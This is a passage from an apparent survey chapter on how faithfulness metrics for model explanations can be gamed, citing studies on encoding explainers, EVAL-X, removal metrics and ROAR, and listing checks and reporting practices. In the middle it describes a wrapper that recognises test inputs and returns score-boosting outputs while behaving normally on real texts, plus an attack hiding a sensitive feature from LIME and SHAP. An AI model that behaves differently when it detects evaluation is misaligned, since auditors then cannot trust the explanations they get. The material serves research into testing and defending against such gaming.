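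For example, the selector can assign a different pixel to each digit from 0 to 9. It receives the whole image, recognises the digit and reveals the pixel assigned to it. The predictor only has to learn which pixel stands for which digit, and can ignore whether the pixel is black or white. The selector does all the classification, and the penalty rewards it for revealing as few pixels as possible.

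Jethani and colleagues found such a code in practice. L2X, an existing method that trains both networks together, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. A network that saw the whole image reached 97.8%.

Encoding can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. Heart imaging is the best guide to a patient's risk if the troponin level is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. A selector can show the relevant image and leave out the troponin result, because its choice of image already reveals that result.

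One test used three artificial datasets in which a single feature determines how the others affect the label. This feature influences every example, so a faithful explanation should always include it. L2X selected it in 24 to 62% of cases, and INVASE, another method that trains both networks together, selected it in 38 to 47%.

### Testing for a code

Retraining a model on the selected features can't detect encoding, because the new model will learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues instead propose EVAL-X, which trains an evaluator on random selections that keep each feature with probability 0.5. A random selection carries no information about the label, so the evaluator can learn only from the values of the features. If the only feature kept is a comma, and commas are equally common in positive and negative reviews, the evaluator should give each label a probability of about 0.5.

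Jethani and colleagues use the same idea in a new explainer, REAL-X, whose predictor also learns from random selections. The selector then searches for small sets of features that help this predictor, but the predictor never adapts to the features it selects. To isolate the effect of this change, they also built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation procedure but trains both networks together. The next table gives the results on handwritten digits.

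| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls almost to chance, about 10%. INVASE also does much worse, but perhaps for a different reason. Jethani and colleagues say it optimised poorly and chose nearly the same pixels for every digit. A low EVAL-X score therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is a code. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is stronger evidence, because they differ mainly in how the predictor learns.

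REAL-X also loses seven percentage points, although its predictor and the evaluator are trained on random selections in the same way. Its selector has probably adapted to some of the predictor's mistakes, which the separately trained evaluator doesn't share, so Goodhart's law applies on a small scale to this remedy too.

On chest X-rays showing either an enlarged or a normal heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, close to chance for two classes of nearly equal size. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best was BASE-X at 2.29. This supports the view that the other methods left out the relevant evidence, but the radiologists judged medical usefulness, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

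### How to beat EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues gamed EVAL-X on film reviews by highlighting real words that are typical of the predicted label. They counted how often each word appeared in the training reviews with each label. For a new review, they highlighted the words most typical of the label the model predicted, compared with the other label. The method uses nothing from the model except its prediction.

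The target model had an accuracy of 92.5%. With ten highlighted words, EVAL-X reached 83.7%, and with 100 words it reached 92.4%. Hsia and colleagues treat a drop of 10% or more as a sign of encoding, so the method passes at both lengths. It fails with very short explanations, since EVAL-X reached only 61.5% with a single word.

A second method needs only one word. If the explainer can query the evaluator, it tries words from the review until one makes the evaluator predict the desired label. If the evaluator is secret, the explainer can train four imitations of it and let them vote. With one word chosen this way, accuracy under EVAL-X was 84.0%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier that reads the hidden label from the word. Accuracy with the imitations fell to 80.0% with ten words and rose to 91.0% with 100.

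The first method may not be a code in the same sense as the comma, because words typical of positive reviews are real evidence that a review is positive. But two models that make the same prediction for different reasons would get identical highlights, so the highlights can't show which reasons a model used. EVAL-X mainly tests whether the selected words support the label, so a high score doesn't show that the target model relied on them.

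An explainer can also select one-sidedly from words that are good evidence. Suppose a review contains both "great" and "boring". In general, 70% of reviews with "great" are positive and 70% of those with "boring" are negative. The explainer shows "great" if the model predicts positive and "boring" if it predicts negative. Given only "great", EVAL-X assigns "positive" a probability of 0.70, and given only "boring", it assigns "negative" the same probability. EVAL-X therefore matches the model's prediction every time, even though the review contains both words whichever prediction the model makes.

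Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, give a formal definition based on conditional dependence. In essence, an explanation encodes if

$$P(y\mid x_S,\ \text{the explainer chose } S)\neq P(y\mid x_S).$$

The right-hand side gives the probability of the label based only on the values of the selected features. The left-hand side also takes into account that the explainer selected them. In the example, if the model's predictions are always correct, knowing that the explainer chose "great" raises the probability of a positive label from 0.70 to 1, and knowing that it chose the full stop raises it from about 0.5 to 1. The definition covers both one-sided evidence, such as "great", and meaningless codes, such as the full stop.

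Encoding can occur even when two networks aren't trained together. Puli and colleagues also found it in explanations generated by a language model. An explainer trained for a fixed target model can't develop an arbitrary code with it, because the target model doesn't adapt, but the explainer can still show only the evidence on one side.

### A model that recognises the test

Changing the target model can also improve the score, even if the explanations stay the same. A model that can recognise the partial texts used in removal metrics can return whatever output improves the score, and behave normally on full texts.

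Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that does this. It can go around any text classifier and any explainer.

1. Train an ordinary classifier and use an explainer to highlight the top 10% of words in each training text.
2. From each text, make one version with only the highlighted words and another without them.
3. Train a second network, the case detector, to recognise whether an input is a full text, highlighted words or remaining text, and in the last two cases which label the classifier had predicted.
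4. For a full text, return the original classifier's output.
5. For highlighted words, return a probability of 1 for the label that the classifier had predicted.
6. For the remaining text, return a probability of 0 for that label.

If the classifier's confidence in the full text is $c$, the highest possible comprehensiveness is $c$ and the lowest possible sufficiency is $c-1$, so comprehensiveness minus sufficiency can't exceed 1. A perfect case detector would reach this limit for any highlights.

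The next table gives results for the film reviews in the ERASER benchmark, before and after adding the wrapper. The sign convention for sufficiency is the opposite of the one Hsia and colleagues use.

| Highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
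| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

With the wrapper, random highlights score 0.77, twice as much as LIME without it. The classifier's F1 score on full reviews stayed at 92.4. Nearly all the improvement came from comprehensiveness. The original classifier was still 77.7% confident without the highlighted words, which left a lot of room for a drop. It was already 85.8% confident when given only those words, so sufficiency had less room to improve.

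The paper contains some mistakes. It reports that the wrapper's confidence in the highlighted words reaches 100%. With attention or integrated gradients, this would make sufficiency zero or negative, but the table gives 0.09 for both. The scores for random words are also identical on film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, before and after adding the wrapper, so one dataset's scores may have been copied by mistake. However, random highlights with the wrapper also beat ordinary LIME on the three other datasets.

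The disguise was also imperfect on two of those datasets, where the F1 score fell by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the case detector mistook some full texts for partial ones. The detector's accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 99.8% across all the datasets and explainers.

The same trick works on the three-word review, with the words "great" (A), "superb" (B) and "slow" (C). The order C, B, A had the worst score, −0.225. We now change the model's output on only four partial texts.

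| Text | A | C | AB | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Altered model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing words in the order C, B, A leaves AB, then A, then nothing. The probability now falls from 0.80 by 0.80, 0.80 and 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.475. Adding words in the same order gives drops of 0.30, −0.20, −0.20 and 0, so sufficiency is −0.025. The combined score is 0.50, more than twice the original model's best score of 0.225. The order A, B, C, which was best for the original model, now scores −0.50. The probability for the full review is still 0.80.

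A defender of the metric could point out that it measured the altered model correctly. The model's output really does collapse without "slow", so on partial texts the new ranking describes it well. But people want an explanation of how the model handles ordinary reviews, and there nothing has changed. (In this tiny example, a single word could itself be a review. With longer texts, scattered fragments are much easier to tell apart from real ones.)

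The wrapper is a deliberate trick that a developer could use to pass an audit. Slack and colleagues had already exploited the same weakness to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP. Unlike the wrapper, which changes only the scores, their attack changes the explanations.

Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such large gains. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies image classifiers trained with an extra objective for their explanations. Objectives that acted directly on the explanations improved faithfulness scores in some cases, but less reliably than they improved plausibility. Models chosen for their resistance to misleading cues didn't necessarily have more faithful explanations. These results don't rule out gaming by a developer who trains specifically for the removal metric.

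### Averages that hide bad explanations

Some metrics score a whole set of explanations at once. By optimising the set jointly, an optimiser can get a good overall score while some explanations remain poor, without changing the target model. The failure is visible only in individual explanations or in the spread of the scores.

In *Optimizing Explanations*, Raedler, Tadesse and colleagues (2025) found this problem in the framework that optimises a weighted sum of faithfulness, robustness and other properties. They kept the faithfulness loss the same and changed only the robustness metric, which measures how much explanations differ between similar inputs. The resulting explanations were very different, particularly for inputs with many features. They had not expected the choice of metric to matter much.

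The differences have been attributed to metrics that evaluate the set as a whole, and to how these metrics interact with the other objectives. The optimiser could achieve the requested balance of properties and still produce inconsistent explanations for nearby inputs.

A robustness metric might add up the squared differences between the attributions for 100 pairs of similar inputs. The total is 1 if the attributions in every pair differ by 0.1, but also if 99 pairs have identical attributions and those in the last pair differ by 1. In the second case, two people with similar inputs get very different explanations. Because both cases have the same robustness score, the faithfulness loss determines which one the optimiser selects.

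Tadesse and colleagues also show how to optimise another robustness metric, the largest difference in the set. This metric gives the two cases different values, 0.1 and 1. But its value is 1 whether the set contains one bad pair or 100 equally bad pairs. Raedler and colleagues therefore call for metrics that evaluate each point separately.

Explainers trained on many inputs have a similar weakness, because training improves the average score. If 99 explanations score 0.70 and one scores −0.30, the average is 0.69, the same as if all 100 scored 0.69. The average is therefore little help to someone who needs to understand one particular decision.

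### When optimising a metric is not gaming

Hsia and colleagues accept that optimising a metric within its rules isn't mere gaming, since benchmarks exist to encourage it. Reducing the error rate on ImageNet required real advances in computer vision, although accuracy doesn't measure everything people want from an image classifier. They object that people can improve scores on removal metrics and EVAL-X without such advances.

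The comparison with ImageNet has limits, because an explainer, unlike a classifier, can usually calculate its own score on a new input. It can therefore adapt to the metric's errors on that input.

The case for optimisation is strongest when the score measures exactly what the user wants. Suppose a filter has blocked someone's post, and the author wants to know which words to delete so that it will pass. If the metric deletes words from the post and runs the same filter, it measures the drop in the filter's confidence, which is what matters to the author. The error $\xi$ is zero, and more optimisation can only help. The result may exploit the filter's odd response to an unusual text, but that doesn't matter, because the author will submit that text. The same result would be a poor explanation of why the filter blocked the original post.

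In other cases, the score remains a proxy, and the argument depends on what the optimiser can change. If the target model was fixed before anyone chose the metric, a wrapper is impossible. If no predictor learns alongside the explainer, the two can't develop an arbitrary code. If the explainer ranks whole words or large regions, there is little room for adversarial masks. Zhou and Shah's beam search meets all three conditions, which may partly explain why they found little overfitting. The conditions don't prevent one-sided selection, or erratic outputs on texts with most words missing.

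Real progress on one faithfulness metric should also bring some progress on others that aim to measure the same thing. Sun finds that on two sets of multiple-choice questions, optimising language models' written explanations for one metric did not consistently improve the others. Goodhart's law applies when optimisation raises the target score, but in one case the target metric barely changed, with a gain of 0.003 and an interval from −0.012 to 0.010.

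Hsia and colleagues leave open the possibility of a good metric. They point to privacy, where researchers proposed and criticised many formal definitions before arriving at differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result.

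## Checking an optimised explanation

No one has found a metric that can't be gamed, so anyone who optimises an explanation has to check the result by other means. The easiest checks only rescore an existing explanation. Others require repeating the optimisation, retraining the target model or recruiting people.

### Held-out metrics

A held-out metric measures explanation quality but was not part of the objective. Zhou and Shah optimised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency with beam search, then scored the same explanations on four other metrics. The first is the share of sentences in which removing the top-ranked word changes the model's decision. The second is the share of words that must be removed, in order of importance, before the decision changes. The other two are the rank correlations for deletion and insertion.

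| Explainer | Top word changes decision (higher is better) | Words removed to change decision (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) | Insertion rank correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| Occlusion | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
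| Random ranking | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Beam search ranks first only in the second column. The metric in that column is the one most similar to the objective, because it removes words in the same order as comprehensiveness and differs only in recording when the decision changes rather than how far the confidence falls.

Beam search scores 0.438 on deletion rank correlation, worse than LIME's 0.527. This could be due to gaming or to a real difference between the metrics. Deletion rank correlation tests each word on its own, so it misses synonyms that comprehensiveness can detect. Occlusion gets a perfect correlation by definition, yet it has to remove 40.6% of the words to change a decision. The failure would be clearer if an explanation scored best on its target metric but close to a random ranking on the others, which didn't happen here.

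The four metrics are also not fully independent, because they all delete words from the sentence and run the same classifier on what is left. If beam search exploited the classifier's odd responses to fragments of text, several of the scores could rise together.

The random ranking scores best in the last column. The metric restores the words from least to most important and rewards a steady rise in confidence. By convention, the ranking places words that count against the prediction at the bottom, below words with no effect. With a correct ranking, the metric therefore restores these words first, so confidence falls before it rises.

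Suppose a review has two words that each raise the probability of "positive" by 0.20 and two that each lower it by 0.05, starting from 0.50. The correct ranking gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, and a rank correlation of 0.6. A random order scores 0.7 on average because it mixes the two kinds of word. Zhou and Shah also reject the obvious fix of leaving out words with negative values. An explainer could then subtract a constant from all its values until only the top word stayed above zero. It would score perfectly whenever removing that word lowered the model's confidence.

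A held-out metric therefore needs its own check. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) add increasing amounts of random damage to an existing explainer's output, then measure how well a metric recovers the known order of the damaged versions. They report that an ordinary removal metric sometimes scores random explanations above ones that match the known answer. However, an optimiser's errors are not random, so a metric that penalises random damage may still give high scores to explanations that game it.

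A held-out metric should also measure faithfulness. Schinagl and colleagues compare the attributions of their explainer, AHA, with outlines of the objects in ImageNet photographs. AHA has a mean average precision of 0.790, close to MDA's 0.796 and well above TIS's 0.705. They take this to confirm that the maps are not an artefact of optimising deletion and insertion. The comparison does rule out meaningless specks, but it measures agreement with outlines that people drew, and a model may recognise an object by its background.

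### Changing the removal method

Rescoring the same explanation with a second removal method takes almost as little work. Schinagl and colleagues give separate results for black, grey and blurred reference images. On insertion minus deletion, the ten explainers and variants they tested on ViT-B/16 rank in the same order with all three. But their refined explainer's measured lead over TIS more than triples, from 0.016 with the black reference to 0.055 with the blurred one.

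Testing with three reference images is lenient. Picard and colleagues tried a wider range and found that the ranking on the deletion metric changed a great deal. If an explanation scores best only under the removal method used to optimise it, its advantage probably comes from that method. Even if it scores best under several removal methods, those methods may share a fault, such as producing images unlike any in the training data.

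Another useful check is to run the model on an input with everything removed. Its output should not favour any class, but Picard and colleagues found that for most reference images the model still confidently predicted one. A deletion curve that ends on such an image partly measures the model's response to the replacement pixels.

### Adding noise to the ranking

LIME and SHAP average a word's effect over many partial texts. Beam search scores a word in the particular texts that its ranking produces, so it might rank a word highly because of one unusual output. To test for this, Zhou and Shah number the words by importance, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$ to each number, and rank the words again.

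With $s=1$, neighbouring words change places 24% of the time, and words five places apart almost never do. With $s=4$, neighbouring words change places 43% of the time and words five places apart 19% of the time, which is a lot for a 19-word sentence. If the high score depended on anomalous outputs, even a few swaps should eliminate it.

All the explainers got worse as the noise increased. Beam search worsened slightly faster than the others on comprehensiveness and on the number of words needed to change a decision, but it still had the best results on both at $s=4$. Zhou and Shah conclude that it overfits to the model only slightly, if at all, and they point out that an explainer with a higher starting score can drop further.

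The test can't detect one-sided selection. If an explanation ranks "great" first and ignores equally good evidence for the opposite answer, "great" will usually stay near the top after noise is added, and the score will remain good.

Zhou and Shah also compared the attributions with human ratings of how positive each word is, on the assumption that an accurate sentiment classifier relies mainly on sentiment words. Beam search's attributions agreed with the ratings better than those of any other explainer except LIME. This is mild evidence that beam search did not exploit the metric, but the comparison assumes part of what an explanation is meant to show, namely which words the classifier relies on.

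### Repeating the optimisation as a control

One has to record held-out scores during the optimisation, not only at the end, to see when the optimiser stopped finding better explanations and began to exploit the metric. If the target score keeps rising while the held-out scores level off or fall, the later steps are suspect.

Hase and colleagues plotted their searches step by step, but only on the metrics being optimised. On models trained with masked inputs, giving Parallel Local Search 1,000 passes per set size instead of 250 raised comprehensiveness from 31.98 to 47.80 on BoolQ and from 15.22 to 24.07 on FEVER. On FEVER, the score was still rising at the end. Without a curve for a metric that the search did not optimise, nobody can tell whether the last 750 passes made the explanations more faithful.

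AHA's refinement steps provide a little of the missing evidence. They optimise deletion and insertion, but they also improve a separate measure, the share of photographs on which the model becomes more confident when the attribution is used to darken the parts it marks as unimportant. Three steps raised this share from 36.8% to 42.3%. If researchers use a held-out metric to decide when to stop, it becomes part of the optimisation, and they need another for the final comparison.

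Another control is to draw random explanations until the budget runs out and keep the best. Hase and colleagues found that this beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. An optimiser should at least beat random draws, but it may do so only because it is better at finding errors in the metric.

One can separate the two by running the same optimisation on a model with random weights. Flexible alignment maps fail this control badly. Picard and colleagues describe earlier checks of the same kind for attributions, in which researchers gradually randomised a model's weights or trained it on random labels. These checks showed that some explainers depended only on the image.

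Scores from the trained and untrained models can be hard to compare, because an untrained classifier's output may hardly change whichever features one removes. If its outputs range only from 0.48 to 0.52, a gain of 0.03 is most of what is available. Comparing the feature rankings as well as the scores therefore helps. If the search highlights the same features on the untrained model, they can't reflect anything the trained model learned. An optimiser that passes this check can still exploit odd behaviour that the trained model acquired during training.

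A trained model of a different kind is a stricter control. Schinagl and colleagues took explanations that MDA had optimised for one vision transformer and scored them on another.

| MDA explanation optimised for | Scored on ViT-B/16 | Scored on ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| The other model | 0.473 | 0.612 |

Each score is the insertion score minus the deletion score on correctly classified photographs. An explanation of the wrong model still gets 76% of the score of the right model's explanation on ViT-B/16, and 86% on ViT-B/32. Only the remaining 24% and 14% are specific to the model being explained. The shared part isn't necessarily wrong, because the two models may well rely on many of the same regions, but a high score alone is little evidence that an explanation captures what distinguishes one model from another.

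### Planting a cue in the training data

None of these checks compares the explanation with a known correct answer. Researchers can create such an answer by retraining the target model so that it has to rely on words they have chosen.

Zhou and Shah first gave every film review a random label, so that the original text no longer predicted it. They then added cues that predicted the label. In one version, they put a word such as "excellent" or "terrible" at the beginning or end of the review. In another, they added a sentence, such as "I like this movie." In the third, they changed common words throughout the text, so that "a", "an" and "the" all became "a" for one label and "the" for the other. They also made versions in which they altered only the reviews with one label.

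Precision measures how much of the cue an explanation finds. If the cue has four words and three of them are among the four top-ranked words, precision is 0.75.

| Planted cue | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Plain gradient | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added word, both labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Added word, one label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Added sentence, both labels | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
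| Added sentence, one label | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Changed words, both labels | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Changed words, one label | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Beam search has its clearest lead when only one label has an added sentence. Removing that sentence turns the review into an ordinary example of the other label, so the model's confidence falls sharply, which produces a high comprehensiveness score. When both labels have added sentences, removing one leaves a text with no cue. The model never saw such a text in training, so its response is hard to predict. Beam search then finds less of the added sentence than LIME does, because of the metric rather than the search itself.

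Even beam search's lead depends on the measure. A second score records how far down the ranking one has to go to find the whole cue, as a share of the text, so lower is better. When the cue was a sentence added for one label, beam search scored 0.38, LIME 0.32 and the plain gradient 0.30. Beam search put more of the sentence at the top but left at least one of its words further down.

An explainer can't optimise precision on a new review, because calculating it requires knowing which words the researchers planted, and the explainer has only the review and the model. But a developer who knows the design of the test can exploit it. The single words always go at the beginning or end, so an explainer that always ranked the first word highest would score about 0.5 without using the model.

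The planted answer isn't entirely reliable either. A model may need only one distinctive word from an added sentence, in which case an explanation would lose precision for correctly ranking the other words low. An explainer may also find an added word every time and still miss a pattern that depends on word order or on something absent from the text.

### Training on masked inputs

Training the target model on masked inputs deals with unfamiliar inputs more directly, because the model learns from data how to respond to partial texts. Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of every text to each training batch, with the original label. Each copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens, the same proportions as in their sufficiency tests. Their comprehensiveness tests keep between 50 and 95%, so the copies match those tests less closely.

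This lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.06 on FEVER to a loss of 1.46 on Evidence Inference. On masked texts, accuracy improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

The scores an optimiser could reach fell sharply on most of the datasets. The next table gives comprehensiveness for ordinary models and models trained with masked inputs.

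| Dataset | Random Search | Parallel Local Search | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.36 → 84.63 | 87.95 → 86.18 | 82.18 → 75.34 |
| BoolQ | 55.78 → 31.62 | 72.78 → 47.80 | 52.02 → 36.25 |
| FEVER | 32.47 → 18.84 | 37.72 → 24.07 | 33.86 → 22.06 |
| MultiRC | 35.29 → 22.19 | 39.95 → 26.96 | 39.75 → 28.57 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.81 → 26.48 | 56.31 → 38.71 | 47.60 → 33.97 |

On BoolQ, Random Search lost 24.16 points and Parallel Local Search's lead over LIME shrank from 21 points to 12. On MultiRC, LIME overtook Parallel Local Search. Hase and colleagues conclude that the metrics are easier to optimise on ordinary models because it is easier to find a set of words that sends their confidence to 0 or 1.

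That is probably part of the reason, but the training may also have changed what the model uses. A model trained to answer from 5% of the words may have learned to use weaker evidence when the best is missing. Removing the best words would then lower its confidence less, even if the earlier scores were entirely genuine.

The main objection to retraining is that the explanation then describes a different model. Hase and colleagues make a similar point when they criticise the usual argument about unfamiliar inputs. Their answer is to use the retrained model for the actual task, so that it becomes the model people want explained. This works for a developer who has not yet released a model, but not for an auditor examining one already in use.

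Random masks also only approximate the masks a search will find, because a search looks for the most extreme outputs, and random training will rarely have covered the masks that produce them. Training on masks from the explainer would match these better, but could take up to 1,000 times as many forward passes. Hase and colleagues tried this only in the last round of training. The explanations kept changing as the model did, and the resulting scores were sometimes similar to those of ordinary models, which suggests that these models had not become as robust.

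### Removing features and retraining

The remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues introduced for image models, uses the explanations themselves to alter the training data.

1. Run the explainer on every training and test input.
2. Remove the top-ranked features from all of them.
3. Train a new model on the altered training inputs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test inputs.

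If accuracy hardly falls, the removed features were not needed for the task, but the original model may still have relied on them. For example, if a review contains both "great" and "superb" and the explainer removes "great", the new model can learn to use "superb".

The retrained model can also learn from the gaps. If an explainer always removes a patch on the left of cat pictures and on the right of dog pictures, the model can classify the pictures by the position of the gap alone. Zheng and colleagues cite this leakage as a main fault of the test, along with the computation needed to retrain a model for each explainer. Hase and colleagues add that the test can evaluate only large sets of explanations, not individual ones.

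Leakage affects text too. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) compares masked fine-tuning with Recursive ROAR, which removes features in stages. Scores from Recursive ROAR were less certain, probably because leaked labels made the faithfulness curve go up and down. With masked fine-tuning, gradient-based explanations became more faithful. One suggested reason is that gradients generally behave better in robust models, which again means the training changed the model being explained.

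Zheng and colleagues try to avoid both leakage and repeated training. They fine-tune one copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing and use it to test every explainer. To test an explanation, they remove a random portion of the features it selects, but never more than the fine-tuning removed. For example, if fine-tuning removed at most 10 words from a 100-word text and an explanation selects 40, a test that normally removes half of the selection would remove 10 words instead of 20. On images, text and time series, their metric recovered the known order of damaged explainers better than earlier metrics did.

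A test that removes only part of an explanation can miss important words when any one of them is enough to keep the decision the same. In the three-word film review, a good explanation selects "great" and "superb". Removing both leaves "slow", with a probability of 0.20, so the decision changes. Removing only one leaves a probability of 0.60 or 0.70, so the decision stays the same. If fine-tuning didn't alter these outputs, a test that removed half of the selection would give the explanation a score of zero, because it records only whether the decision is right and ignores smaller changes in confidence. The result still describes a fine-tuned copy, not the original model.

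### Testing whether explanations help people

Zhou and Shah argue that the final test should be whether an explanation makes a measurable difference to someone using it. People want explanations to help them find misleading cues during development, check a model for unfair treatment, or decide when to follow its advice. Zhou and Shah cite studies that cast doubt on whether existing explanations help with any of these tasks.

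In one kind of study, people predict what the model will do on new inputs. Some participants see optimised explanations, some see explanations of the same length from an ordinary explainer, and some see none. The second group matters because the first might do better simply from having more to read. OPeX, the explainer trained to describe another model's behaviour, passed a user study of this general kind.

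In another kind of test, researchers give people a model with a planted fault, such as reliance on a watermark, and record how many find it and how long they take. This is closer to an auditor's work. It also identifies explanations that are faithful but useless, such as a ranking that lists the watermark's pixels among thousands of others.

These studies need many participants. Each group must make about 1,250 independent predictions to give the study an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in prediction accuracy from 70% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the number needed is higher. A small study that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is useless.

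Explanations that help people make better decisions aren't necessarily faithful either. They can help because they look tidier when the model is right, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation. A harder test is to have people predict the model's outputs on inputs it gets wrong, since they can't succeed just by working out the right answer.

### What to report

Few projects can afford every check, but readers can judge an optimised explanation only if they know which ones its developers ran. A useful report would include:

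- the exact objective, with its removal method and the direction of each score
- the number of model passes for each explanation, and any settings tuned on the same score
- any retraining of the target model, with its accuracy before and after
- target and held-out scores at several points during the optimisation
- the best score from random explanations on the same budget, and the score on a randomised model
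- results with a second removal method, and the model's output when everything is removed
- the spread of scores across individual inputs and across models trained from different random seeds
- results on planted cues and with users, or a plain statement that nobody tested these.
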